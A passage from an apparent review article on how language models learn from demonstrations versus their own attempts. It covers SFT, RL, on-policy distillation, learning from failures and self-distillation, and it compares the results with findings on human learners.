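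Hong and colleagues then trained the weak student on the teacher's written solutions before starting on-policy distillation. Its accuracy on a mathematics test stayed between 45.7% and 47.1% as the number of passes through these solutions increased from one to four. But the extra passes raised its accuracy after 100 updates of on-policy distillation from 45.9% to 56.2%. With enough preparation, on-policy distillation also beat further training on the teacher's solutions when both used the same questions and the same number of updates. Larger Qwen and Llama students benefited from preparation too.

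This resembles expertise reversal in that demonstrations are the better source at first and the student's own attempts are better later. However, the pass rate would not have predicted the change, because it barely moved while the student was becoming ready to learn from its own attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes related work in which models with higher accuracy after SFT were weaker after identical RL. The kind of demonstration can also matter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Llama model learned substantially from RL with scarce data or unreliable grading only after SFT on full reasoning traces, not after SFT on final answers.

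Models that have already been post-trained don't seem to need this step. Zhao and colleagues tried a round of SFT on the teacher's solutions before distillation on the student's stored attempts. The extra step hurt the Qwen3 students, which their developers had already post-trained. The 4B student scored 52.2% with it and 57.4% without it, and the 1.7B student scored 30.0% with it and 39.8% without it.

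### Whether demonstrations harm skilled models

Expertise reversal, in its strong form, means that skilled learners do worse with demonstrations than with practice. Even among students, the advantage of examples sometimes disappears without reversing. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a geometry experiment in which worked examples helped less knowledgeable students, while more knowledgeable students did about equally well with examples and practice.

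Demonstrations can harm language models that already do well. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the SFT copy failed questions it had previously solved, and Kajitsuka and colleagues found that most student models got worse at mathematics. But neither result shows that harm grows with skill. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the extra demonstrations lowered the weaker student model's score by 9.8 points and the stronger one's by 5.2.

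Some evidence suggests that unnecessary help can also be harmful during practice. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) tested agents that sometimes received extra information about a task while practicing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, plain RL scored 25.6. Giving the information only after eight failures out of eight raised the score to 27.4, but also practicing every task with the information lowered it to 20.1. The results don't follow a consistent pattern, since a cutoff between these extremes did worse than plain RL while a looser one did slightly better. The help was also a hint in the prompt rather than a demonstration to copy.

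### Redundancy in students, distance in models

Redundancy is the usual explanation for expertise reversal in students, but it should do models little harm. A better explanation for harm in models is how much a demonstration differs from the model's own writing. Li and colleagues found that long traces mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but", which have more to do with style than with mathematics.

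The two explanations lead to different advice. If redundancy were the problem, skilled models would need shorter demonstrations, or none. If distance is the problem, they could still learn from full solutions in a more familiar style, such as solutions rewritten in their own words.

Distance also helps explain why a stronger teacher is not always better. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on solutions from each of 11 teachers, with three runs per pair. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on the researchers' tests, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%. Yet the student Qwen2.5-3B scored 34.2% when trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions and 29.6% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. Qwen3-14B, a much stronger student, did better with DeepSeek-R1 (77.1% against 74.6%). That fits the idea of a capacity gap, but a weak Llama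 student also did better with DeepSeek-R1, so the student's skill doesn't by itself determine which teacher is best.

The most familiar solutions were not the best either, since they contain little that is new. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for tokens that the student finds unlikely but still ranks near the top of its list. For a whole solution, they calculate

rank–surprisal ratio = (sum of the tokens' ranks) / (sum of the tokens' surprisals),

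where a token's rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, and its surprisal is the amount it adds to the SFT loss. A lower ratio is better. In the equation with the absolute value of 2x − 5, the student gives the "or" that opens the second case a probability of 5%. If "or" is its second choice, the ratio for this token is 2/3.0 ≈ 0.67. A token with a probability of 0.1% in 40th place has a ratio of 5.8. A token with a probability of 90% has a ratio of 9.5, because the student learns almost nothing from it, though such tokens count for little in the ratio for the whole solution.

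This measure predicted how much students learned from different teachers much better than the teachers' own ability did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. It might also explain why demonstrations helped the stronger models more in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. As a model improves, DeepSeek-R1's solutions may become more familiar to it and so easier to learn from. Greater skill would then make both demonstrations and the model's own attempts more productive, and D(p), the difference between the two gains, could rise or fall.

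### An experiment to trace D(p)

None of these studies measures D(p) itself. A direct test would vary the difficulty of the training questions and the skill of the model separately:

1. Save one model at three points in its training and measure each version's pass rate on a large set of questions.
2. Divide the questions into five groups by difficulty, with the same mix of subjects in each, and keep the groups the same for all three versions.
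3. Train copies of each version on each group, some by SFT on demonstrations and others by RL, with the best learning rate for each method.
4. Give every copy the same new test, including questions of all levels, with a length limit that rarely cuts off an answer.

*Learning What to Learn* (2026) sampled 64 answers per question to sort questions by difficulty for each model, which is a sensible minimum. If a model's true pass rate on a question is 10%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 64 attempts and 11 with eight. But a model with a true pass rate of 1% on a question would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the hardest group would need perhaps a thousand attempts per question.

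Since the result may depend on how researchers define an equal budget, they should run SFT both with the same number of questions as RL and with the same amount of computation. With three repetitions, that makes 45 RL runs and 90 SFT runs. At the speed Ma and colleagues report, 45 RL runs of 120 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 2,900 GPU hours, which many university groups could afford.

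If D depends only on the pass rate, it should be the same when two versions have equal pass rates on different groups of questions. To test the explanation based on distance, the researchers could add a second set of demonstrations that are equally correct but have a lower rank–surprisal ratio. If D rises with these demonstrations while the pass rate stays the same, the point where the student's own attempts become better depends on the match between teacher and student as well as on the student's skill.

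## Whether failing first makes a later demonstration more useful

Students who attempt a problem, fail and then see the solution often understand it better than students who see the solution first. A language model can benefit in the same way only if the failure has some lasting effect on it, and failures in ordinary reinforcement learning often have no such effect.

If all eight attempts at the equation with the absolute value of 2x − 5 end with the answer 7, every attempt gets a weight of zero, so a later demonstration trains the same model that existed before the attempts. Some training runs also penalize drift from the starting model, and this penalty still applies after a failed group, but it only pulls the model back toward its starting point.

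*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this result formally and shows that the update gets weaker as the scores in a group become more alike. Groups without any success are common. In a run with 16 attempts per question, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end.

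### How a failure can leave a trace

A failed attempt does change the model if another attempt in its group succeeds, because the failure then gets a negative weight. Models can learn a lot from these penalties. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) calculated the weights as usual and then left either the successes or the failures out of the update. The models that learned only from failures generalized best, although those that learned from both fitted the training questions best.

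Developers can also change the scoring so that a group of failed attempts still contributes to training. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group. If eight real attempts score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, the nine scores have a mean of 1/9 and a sample standard deviation of 1/3, so each failure gets a weight of about −0.33. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses a judge model to score the steps of wrong attempts, so that an attempt with mostly correct steps ranks above one with few.

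A model learns little from a penalty about what to do instead. Suppose that after writing "x = 7", the model ends the solution with a probability of 95% and writes the "or" that opens the second case with a probability of 5%. If these were the only two options, lowering the first probability to 90% would raise the second to 10%. But there are thousands of other options, and much of the freed probability may go to different mistakes.

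The failed attempt can also stay in the prompt, where the model can read it without any change to its weights. Finally, a failure can help without affecting the learner, by helping the teacher choose what to show. A teacher who sees eight answers of 7 knows to explain the second case. This last possibility needs a separate test, because developers could get the same benefit by collecting failures from one copy of the model and training another.

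### Practice before demonstrations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both orders. The demonstrations were DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 46,000 mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 21.2 | 47.3 |
| RL only | 21.2 | 49.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 10.5 | 37.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.5 | 52.5 |

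Demonstrations hurt the model's performance when they came after practice. It lost 12 of the 15.4 points it had gained from reinforcement learning and finished about ten points below a model that had seen only the demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. RL left the model with very low entropy, so it was nearly certain of most tokens. When SFT began, entropy rose sharply and accuracy fell. Entropy then declined slowly and leveled off after about 90 updates. In a base model given SFT without RL first, entropy rose only briefly, then kept falling as accuracy improved. Fu and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model less able to learn from later training.

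A model that puts most of its probability on its own way of writing also assigns less to someone else's text. If RL lowers the probability of a token in a DeepSeek-R1 demonstration from 5% to 0.5%, that token adds 5.3 to the SFT loss instead of 3.0. Demonstrations may therefore disrupt a model more if it has already been trained with RL. This would fit the earlier evidence that demonstrations do harm when they are far from what the model would write, but the experiment did not test this possibility.

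The two stages had unequal budgets. SFT made three passes through its data at a learning rate five times that of RL, which ran for 500 updates. A strong final SFT stage could erase what the model had learned from RL, but erasure by itself should leave the score near the 47.3% for SFT alone, not at 37.4%. A more serious concern is that the paper's scores are inconsistent. Its main comparison of methods gives 54.3% for SFT alone and 54.5% for SFT followed by RL, which would mean that RL added almost nothing. That comparison includes no second measurement of RL followed by SFT.

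The experiment also provides little evidence about failure itself. The model's average score rose by 15 points during RL, so it had already succeeded often before it saw the demonstrations. It was more like an advanced student given beginners' examples than like Kapur's students, who had never found the right method.

Other research on order is mostly about how much to demonstrate before practice begins. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) fixed the total number of passes through the data and found that a little SFT followed by more RL gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, although a pass of RL takes more computation than a pass of SFT. In mathematics, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT followed by RL does not consistently beat RL alone. Demonstrating first therefore does not always help, but these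 studies provide no good evidence for demonstrating last.

### When the model can read its own failure

When a model's tool call fails, the program running the model normally keeps the call and its error message in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does. He gave six instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He made each failing call by altering a correct one, such as by dropping a required argument, and then compared the model's probability of writing that call before and after it saw the call fail.

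After the models saw a failed call, its probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after seeing it and in none before.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that the program had received the call. Most of the effect remained, and he attributes 83% of it to the call's wording being in the prompt. The models were copying the text of the call, and being told that it had failed was not enough to stop them. Telling them not to repeat failed calls did not help either. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

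Exact repeats of a failed call were 2.6 times as common when the call was deleted and the model started again as when the call was left in the prompt. Deleting the call restores the original prompt, so a model that always picks its most likely token does the same thing again.

These results don't rule out productive failure. The models got only an error message, while Kapur's students got a full lesson on the correct method. The models were tiny, and within each family the larger one repeated itself less, so the problem may be much smaller in current agents. The experiment does show that keeping a failure in a model's context is not enough to make the model learn from it.

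### Using failures to choose what to show

Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Meets Specialists*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about traffic scenes using tools such as object detectors. After RL, they selected the questions on which the agent's average reward was still below 0.8. They had a much larger model, Kimi K3, answer these questions without seeing the agent's attempts, then trained the agent on the successful solutions with SFT.

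On one test, accuracy was 44.4% after RL alone and 44.8% after additional demonstrations chosen by weakness. It fell to 41.2% when the demonstrations were for randomly chosen questions. The three methods ranked the same way on a second test, scoring 0.692, 0.694 and 0.684 respectively. Each result comes from a single run, and the 0.4-point gain over RL alone is too small to mean much. The clearer benefit of choosing by weakness was avoiding the harm from unnecessary demonstrations, as in ReLIFT.

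The agent also went through RL before SFT without the collapse that Fu and colleagues saw. One reason may be that Kang and colleagues used a form of SFT that trains only a small set of added weights, which limits how much SFT can change the model.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, used a model's failures to choose training text for a fresh copy of its base model. They first trained a model by RL and searched its attempts for short phrases that predict failure. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, these included "let's recheck", and attempts with such phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. For stronger models, the phrases tended to name operations, such as "the inverse of A". Wang and Chen then collected 35 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text containing the phrases, trained the original base model on that text, and ran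 RL again from there. The model that had failed was not used again, so its failures could help only by determining which text was selected.

In 10 of 11 settings, training on the selected text beat training on an equal amount of text chosen with neutral phrases, but the margins were small. In the setting with three repetitions that showed the largest gain, the final scores were 38.2% with the selected text, 36.2% with the neutral text and 37.4% with no added text. Most other results come from single runs, and scores vary by about a point between runs.

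Training on the text seems to have taught missing operations better than self-correction. Before the added training, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 56 times it wrote "the inverse of A", but afterward it succeeded about half the time. When the smaller model wrote "let's recheck", it succeeded 5.6% of the time before the training and 6.3% after, although it now used the phrase almost four times as often. Wang and Chen also show that RL alone doesn't remove these failures. While accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.2% to 47%, the share of attempts containing the failure phrases stayed between 5% and 7%.

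### Corrections of a model's own mistakes

The teacher can also see the failed attempt and write a solution that responds to it. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, had each student model attempt every problem five times and sorted the problems by how the student failed. If the student gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, the teacher explained the mistake behind it. If the answers were all different, the teacher supplied a complete method. If the student failed only occasionally, the teacher kept the correct beginning of the attempt and repaired the rest.

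The teacher wrote five corrections for each problem. Zhu and colleagues kept the correct one whose opening steps, after the point of the mistake, the student found most likely. In 90% of the training examples, the student saw its failed attempt in the prompt and learned to produce the correction. These are average scores on five mathematics tests, with the same problems, teacher and number of examples in every row:

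| Training solutions | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | DeepSeek-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Written in reply to the failure, one correct version chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Written in reply to the failure, most likely version chosen | 79.0 | 80.0 |

Replying to the failure added 0.7 and 0.9 points, and choosing a version close to the student's own writing added another 2.4 and 1.0. The gains from replying to the failure could be partly chance, since repeated runs of a larger version of the experiment varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Corrections could also be worse than ordinary solutions. The Llama model scored only 72.9% when the teacher was told, for every kind of failure, to keep the correct beginning and change only the mistake.

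Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, had less success with corrections. They trained Qwen3 models on their own attempts, which were scored by a copy of the same model that could see a worked solution. In some runs they replaced a quarter, half or all of these updates with SFT on verified corrections of the model's own mistakes. The models got better at predicting corrections on new problems but no better at recovering when they had to continue from one of their own mistakes. When all updates were replaced, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.3 points lower on competition problems than it had before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points lower.

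This pilot was small, with 125 and 102 questions, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of the held-out questions, so there was little room for improvement. It still shows that a model can learn what a correction looks like without learning to make one.

### Whose mistakes teach more

Research on students also predicts that a model learns more from its own failures than from another model's. Some of the best evidence comes from attempts to teach models to correct themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into solutions and trained models to notice and repair them. The models learned to fix the artificial errors but not their own, even though both covered the same general range.

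A model's own mistakes can also become less useful for training as the model changes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model trained on a fixed set of corrected attempts got better at repairing the original model's attempts but worse at repairing its own new ones. Mistakes seem to be useful for learning self-correction when the learner still makes them, and who first made a mistake is only a rough guide to whether the learner still does.

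A mistake may even be easier to recognize when it appears to be someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models used correction words such as "wait" far more often when an error appeared in outside text than when the same error appeared in their own answer. A teacher who wants a model to examine its failed attempt might therefore do better to present it as a draft for review.

Another model's failures can be instructive as well. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained students to work at a computer's command line:

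| Demonstrations | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successful ones from Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| 2,500 failed ones from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| 8,100 successful ones from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The larger student model learned slightly more from DeepSeek's failures than from over three times as many successes by Claude, probably because DeepSeek's attempts contain more checking that a student can reuse. It learned even more from DeepSeek's successes, though there were also more of them.

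SFT on wrong solutions can also beat SFT on correct ones when the model is tested on a different subject from the one it trained on. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% in mathematics after training on wrong solutions to general questions and 35.4% after training on correct ones, but one small test accounts for most of the gap. The kind of mistake seems to matter too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), preference training worked better with wrong solutions that a model had written to be plausible than with ordinary wrong ones.

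One model's failures also helped another model in Wang and Chen's experiments. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 1.9 points higher with text selected using the failure phrases of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model than with the neutral text.

None of these experiments trains two copies of a model on the same correct solutions, one with its own failures and the other with another model's. They therefore support only a narrower prediction, that mistakes like the learner's own are better for teaching it to correct itself. The prediction about order has less support. None of the experiments shows that failing prepares a model to learn from a demonstration, and the one direct comparison of the two orders suggests that demonstrating first works better. Failures do seem to help in choosing what to demonstrate.

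### An experiment on order

A fair test of order would start from one model and a set of questions that it fails in all of 64 attempts, so that practice really does begin with failure. Four copies would get the same number of demonstrations and 200 updates of RL:

| Copy | Before the demonstrations | Demonstrations | After the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 updates of RL | Written from the question alone | 100 updates of RL |
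| B | 100 updates of RL | Written in reply to the model's failures | 100 updates of RL |
| C | 100 updates of RL, then back to the starting model | The same as for B | 100 updates of RL |
| D | Nothing | The same as for A | 200 updates of RL |

RL would have to penalize groups in which every attempt fails, as *NGRPO* does. With plain GRPO, copy A would hardly change before the demonstrations, so it would amount to copy D with half the practice. Every copy ends with RL because practicing after the lesson gives a group an advantage, which weakened the Australian experiments with children. The researchers should also tune the SFT learning rate separately for each copy, since a rate that suits a fresh model may damage a practiced one.

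The test should include transfer questions, where failing first helped students most. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so each copy would need several runs.

If A beat D, attempting first would help even when the teacher ignores the failures. If B beat A, the teacher's use of the failures would help too. Comparing B with C would show whether the learner itself has to fail, because both get the same demonstrations but only B keeps what it learned from failing. If B and C did equally well, developers could collect failures once and use them to teach a fresh copy.

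## Rewriting a worked solution in the learner's own words

A worked example can show every step of a solution and still leave out the reasons. In one physics textbook example, a block hangs from a knot that joins three strings. The solution adds up the forces on the knot, with no explanation of why it uses the knot and not the block. The reason is that all three strings pull on the knot, which stays at rest, so the three forces must cancel. A student who misses this can follow the whole example and still not know where to begin on the next problem.

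Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self explanations*, studied whether students supply such reasons themselves. Eight students each spent 8 to 29 hours working through several chapters of the textbook. After mastering the background chapters, they read three worked examples while thinking aloud. The four students who later did best on the test problems averaged 82% and had given about 15 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given about 3. The better students also noticed more accurately when they didn't understand something, and the weaker ones relied heavily on the examples when solving problems.

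The study can't show that explaining caused the learning, since students who understand more also have more to explain. Prompts to explain were associated with smaller benefits in the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues. Perhaps students who explain spontaneously do so where something is missing, while prompted students also explain steps that were already clear.

During SFT, a model can't generate an explanation of why the solution starts with the knot. But its developers can have it rewrite the solution in its own words, adding the missing reasons, and then train it on the new version.

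### From STaR to self-distillation

The model reads a question x together with a solution s and writes its own version, r. The developers then remove s and train the model to produce r from the question alone:

writing: r is sampled from p(r | x, s)

training: loss = −log p(r | x)

Ideally, the rewritten solution keeps the content of the original in a form that the model could have written itself. The risk arises because the model knows the answer when it rewrites the solution, but won't know it when it has to solve a new problem.

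*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an early form of this method. A model tried to solve many problems, with a few solved examples in its prompt. For each problem it got wrong, the researchers gave it the correct final answer, and it wrote reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on these solutions and the ones it had got right by itself, and repeated the process. This improved the model's reasoning, but only if it could already solve some problems. The method failed with GPT-2 even in arithmetic. Questions with only two possible answers were also a problem, because a model often gets them right with bad reasoning.

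The final answer is a weak hint. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the solutions to |2x − 5| = 9, and a model that usually stops at x = 7 is shown that the answer is 5. The model may realize that there is a second case, which gives x = −2, or it may find x = 7 and subtract 2 for an invented reason. A check of the final answer accepts both versions.

Many methods from 2026 that show the model a full solution are called self-distillation. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues have the model write an attempt from the question alone. A second copy of the model reads the same attempt with a demonstration in its prompt, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's at every token. This works like on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, except that the second copy's only advantage is having seen the demonstration.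 *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the second copy's probabilities as the complete target, when they could instead just show which direction to improve in.

### Expert solutions with missing steps

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, apply the idea to problems a model can't solve. Human experts have written good solutions to many such problems, but SFT on them makes post-trained models worse at reasoning. Mendes and colleagues attribute this mainly to the steps experts skip. A phrase like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" is enough for a human reader, but a model trained on it learns to jump to results it can't reliably reach without the steps in between. Expert solutions also rarely include the false starts and corrections that many models rely on.

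The DAIL method first gives the model both the problem and the expert's solution. It prompts the model to reason as if it were solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result and never to mention the solution. In one geometry problem, the expert assumed without proof that an angle was acute, and the model's version proved it. On average, the rewritten solutions were four times as long as the originals.

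This prompt worked less well for models trained to write long reasoning traces, which kept referring to the solution they had been given. For these models, one copy of the model is given only the problem and proposes each token. A second copy, also given the solution, accepts the proposed token if it assigns that token a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise replaces it with a token of its own.

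Some rewritten solutions still cheat. In one of them, the model ignored the irrational part of a result because the known answer had none. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues use a third copy of the model, which sees only the final answer and a list of intermediate results from the solution. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next without justification. At every token, training reduces

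loss = D(student ‖ guided copy) − γ · D(student ‖ shortcut copy),

where D is the KL divergence, the guided copy is the one that sees the full solution, and γ is 0.1. The student therefore moves towards the guided copy and slightly away from the shortcut copy.

Suppose the student can continue a solution by either deriving the next result or just stating it. The guided copy gives the derivation a probability of 60%, and the shortcut copy gives it 10%. Without the second term, the loss would be lowest if the student also gave the derivation 60%, but adding that term raises the best value to about 67%.

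To test the method, Mendes and colleagues took 903 problems from past years of the AIME and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts. They trained copies of this model on the 417 problems with DAIL and with RL, then tested them on other problems:

| Pass@1 and pass@128 (%) | Untrained | RL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 9.8 and 51.7 | 9.0 and 53.3 | 8.8 and 63.3 |
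| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 4.1 and 41.0 | 4.2 and 40.0 | 4.3 and 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 6.8 and 33.5 | 7.7 and 32.8 | 6.4 and 37.8 |

With 128 attempts per problem, DAIL solved 7, 5 and 17 more problems than the untrained model. RL changed the number solved by at most three on any test. RL could learn a little because some of the 417 training problems were within the model's reach. Mendes and colleagues found that the RL-trained model did well on the training problems, which suggests that it had fitted a few lucky successes. A larger RL run on more than 40,000 other problems reduced pass@128 by 6 to 14 points.

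DAIL's success rate on single attempts (pass@1) was slightly lower than the untrained model's on two of the three tests, so the method helps most when a developer can run many attempts and can recognize a correct one. The trade-off is clearer in a test with small mazes, where RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 13.5% to 43.5% and DAIL raised it only to 20.6%. But with 128 attempts, the model trained with RL solved 48% of the mazes, while the one trained with DAIL solved all of them.

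Simpler methods made the model worse when applied to the same 417 problems, whether they used SFT on the human solutions or SFT on reasoning that the model wrote after seeing only the final answer, as in *STaR*. The extra term in the loss seems to matter less than the rewriting. On BeyondAIME, following the guided copy alone raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and adding the shortcut copy raised it to 46%.

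The model also has to be good enough to fill the gaps in a worked solution. DAIL did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on BeyondAIME, where its pass@1 started at 0.6%. It did help a Llama model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Like the weaker students in the physics study, a weak model may be unable to explain a solution to itself.

### The same solution in different words

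DAIL changes the wording of a solution as well as adding steps. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, changed mainly the wording. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a model with 27 billion parameters, paraphrase human solutions to competition mathematics problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. They then trained smaller models from the same family by SFT:

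| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 30 |
| Human solutions, paraphrased | 20 | 37 |
| The 27B model's own correct solutions | 23 | 34 |
| The 27B model's own wrong solutions | 19 | 32 |

Paraphrasing also helped in programming, where accuracy rose by 5 to 18 points in three models. The 9-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on the paraphrased solutions than on the larger model's own. The 2-billion-parameter model may have learned very little from the human originals, since it had already reached 17% without training when its prompt contained four solved examples.

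Chandra and colleagues attribute the gains to familiarity, because the paraphrased text is more predictable to models. But perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, fell only slightly, from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases could also have made some steps clearer, despite the instructions. A larger model wrote them, so the experiment shows that rewriting can make human solutions easier to learn from, but not that a learner can do the rewriting itself.

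### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

When a model can already solve a problem, showing it the answer before it writes a solution can make that solution much worse training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, either from the question alone or with the correct answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only correct solutions, used the same problems in both conditions, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

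The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the untrained model. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points. The loss was 4.9 points on school mathematics, 27.2 points on the AIME, and between 9 and 10 points in programming, where the model saw a reference program instead of an answer. There was no clear loss on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge.

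Most of the harm came from the request and not from the answer being visible:

| What the model saw when it wrote the solutions | MATH-500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 95.1 |
| Answer, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| Answer, with an instruction to derive it first and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

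A model that is given the answer to a problem and asked for a solution often states the answer near the beginning and then argues towards it. Of the 935 solutions written with the answer in view, 438 stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning. A model trained on only these 438 scored 64.2%. Lee and colleagues deleted the line in each solution where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of the text, and a copy trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%. The copy trained on the unedited solutions stated its answer early more often on new problems, where it had to guess, and failed to finish 7.4% of its solutions, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

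The damage also depends on how much the model has left to learn. A weaker model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, still improved with answer-aware solutions, from 79.6% to 82.4%, but it reached 89.7% with solutions written without the answer.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found an even larger effect when the model saw a complete solution with all its reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 800 of its own correct solutions:

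| Training solutions | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Written from the question alone | about 12,000 | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with a full solution in view | about 2,000 | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed uncertainty. They counted how often the model used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On a set of problems that the model solved in an eighth to half of its attempts, its responses contained about 183 of these words on average. When the model was given the full solution, they contained about 9. These words often mark the points where a model reconsiders a step, which it has no need to do when it already has the solution.

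The solutions in the last row were also much shorter, so either the loss of doubt or the shorter length could have caused the difference. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during ordinary RL. Accuracy fell, though by less than in self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by the same group, trained two other models on their own correct solutions written without expressions of uncertainty. Their AIME scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, but the test had 30 problems, so the models solved only two and four fewer.

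The harm persists when the student writes the text and a copy of the student that sees the solution only scores it. When the copy saw the full solution, this training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME performance by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the copy saw only the solution's final write-up and not its long reasoning.

Yet the same method had beaten RL in chemistry, with shorter answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks. The chemistry training and test questions came in the same six types, so a model could learn a short routine for each. The mathematics tests contained many kinds of problem that the model had not practiced. When Kim and colleagues used self-distillation to train another model on at most 128 mathematics questions, it quickly reached high scores on them with much shorter answers, but its scores on new problems fell. The drop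 was largest when the model had the fewest training questions.

### An invented battery

*A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (Xu, 2026) shows that ordinary test questions can miss this kind of harm. Xu invented a battery with two rules that no model could have seen before and taught them to MiniCPM5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model wrote solutions to 128 practice questions, in one condition with a sheet of the rules and in the other with the same sheet and a worked solution to each question. Xu kept the solutions with correct final answers, trained a copy of the model on each condition's set, and tested the copies without the sheet or any worked solution.

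One rule says how much charge the battery can deliver. A higher current I reduces the usable charge:

usable charge = Q · (1 − k · √(I / I₀)).

All practice questions on this rule involved one constant current, but some test questions had two currents in a row. In one, Q is 20 ampere-hours, k is 1/6, I₀ is 4 amperes, and the battery starts 70% full. It delivers 9 amperes for 35 minutes and then 16 amperes for 15 minutes.

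1. At 9 amperes, the usable charge is 20 · (1 − 1.5/6) = 15 ampere-hours. In 35 minutes the battery delivers 5.25 ampere-hours, which is 35% of 15, so it is still 35% full.
2. At 16 amperes, the usable charge is 20 · (1 − 2/6) = 13.33 ampere-hours. In 15 minutes the battery delivers 4 ampere-hours, which is 30% of 13.33, so it ends 5% full.

Someone who uses 15 ampere-hours for both parts gets 8.3%, and one who ignores the rule and uses 20 ampere-hours for both gets 23.75%. The solver has to apply the rule a second time, with a different current, but needs no new knowledge to do so.

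On questions with values that never appeared in training, both copies answered 87.5% of the one-step questions correctly. On the two-step questions, the copy trained on solutions written from the rule sheet alone scored 58.3%, and the copy trained on solutions written from both the sheet and a worked solution scored 23.6%. A test with only one-step questions, the kind both copies had practiced, would have missed this difference.

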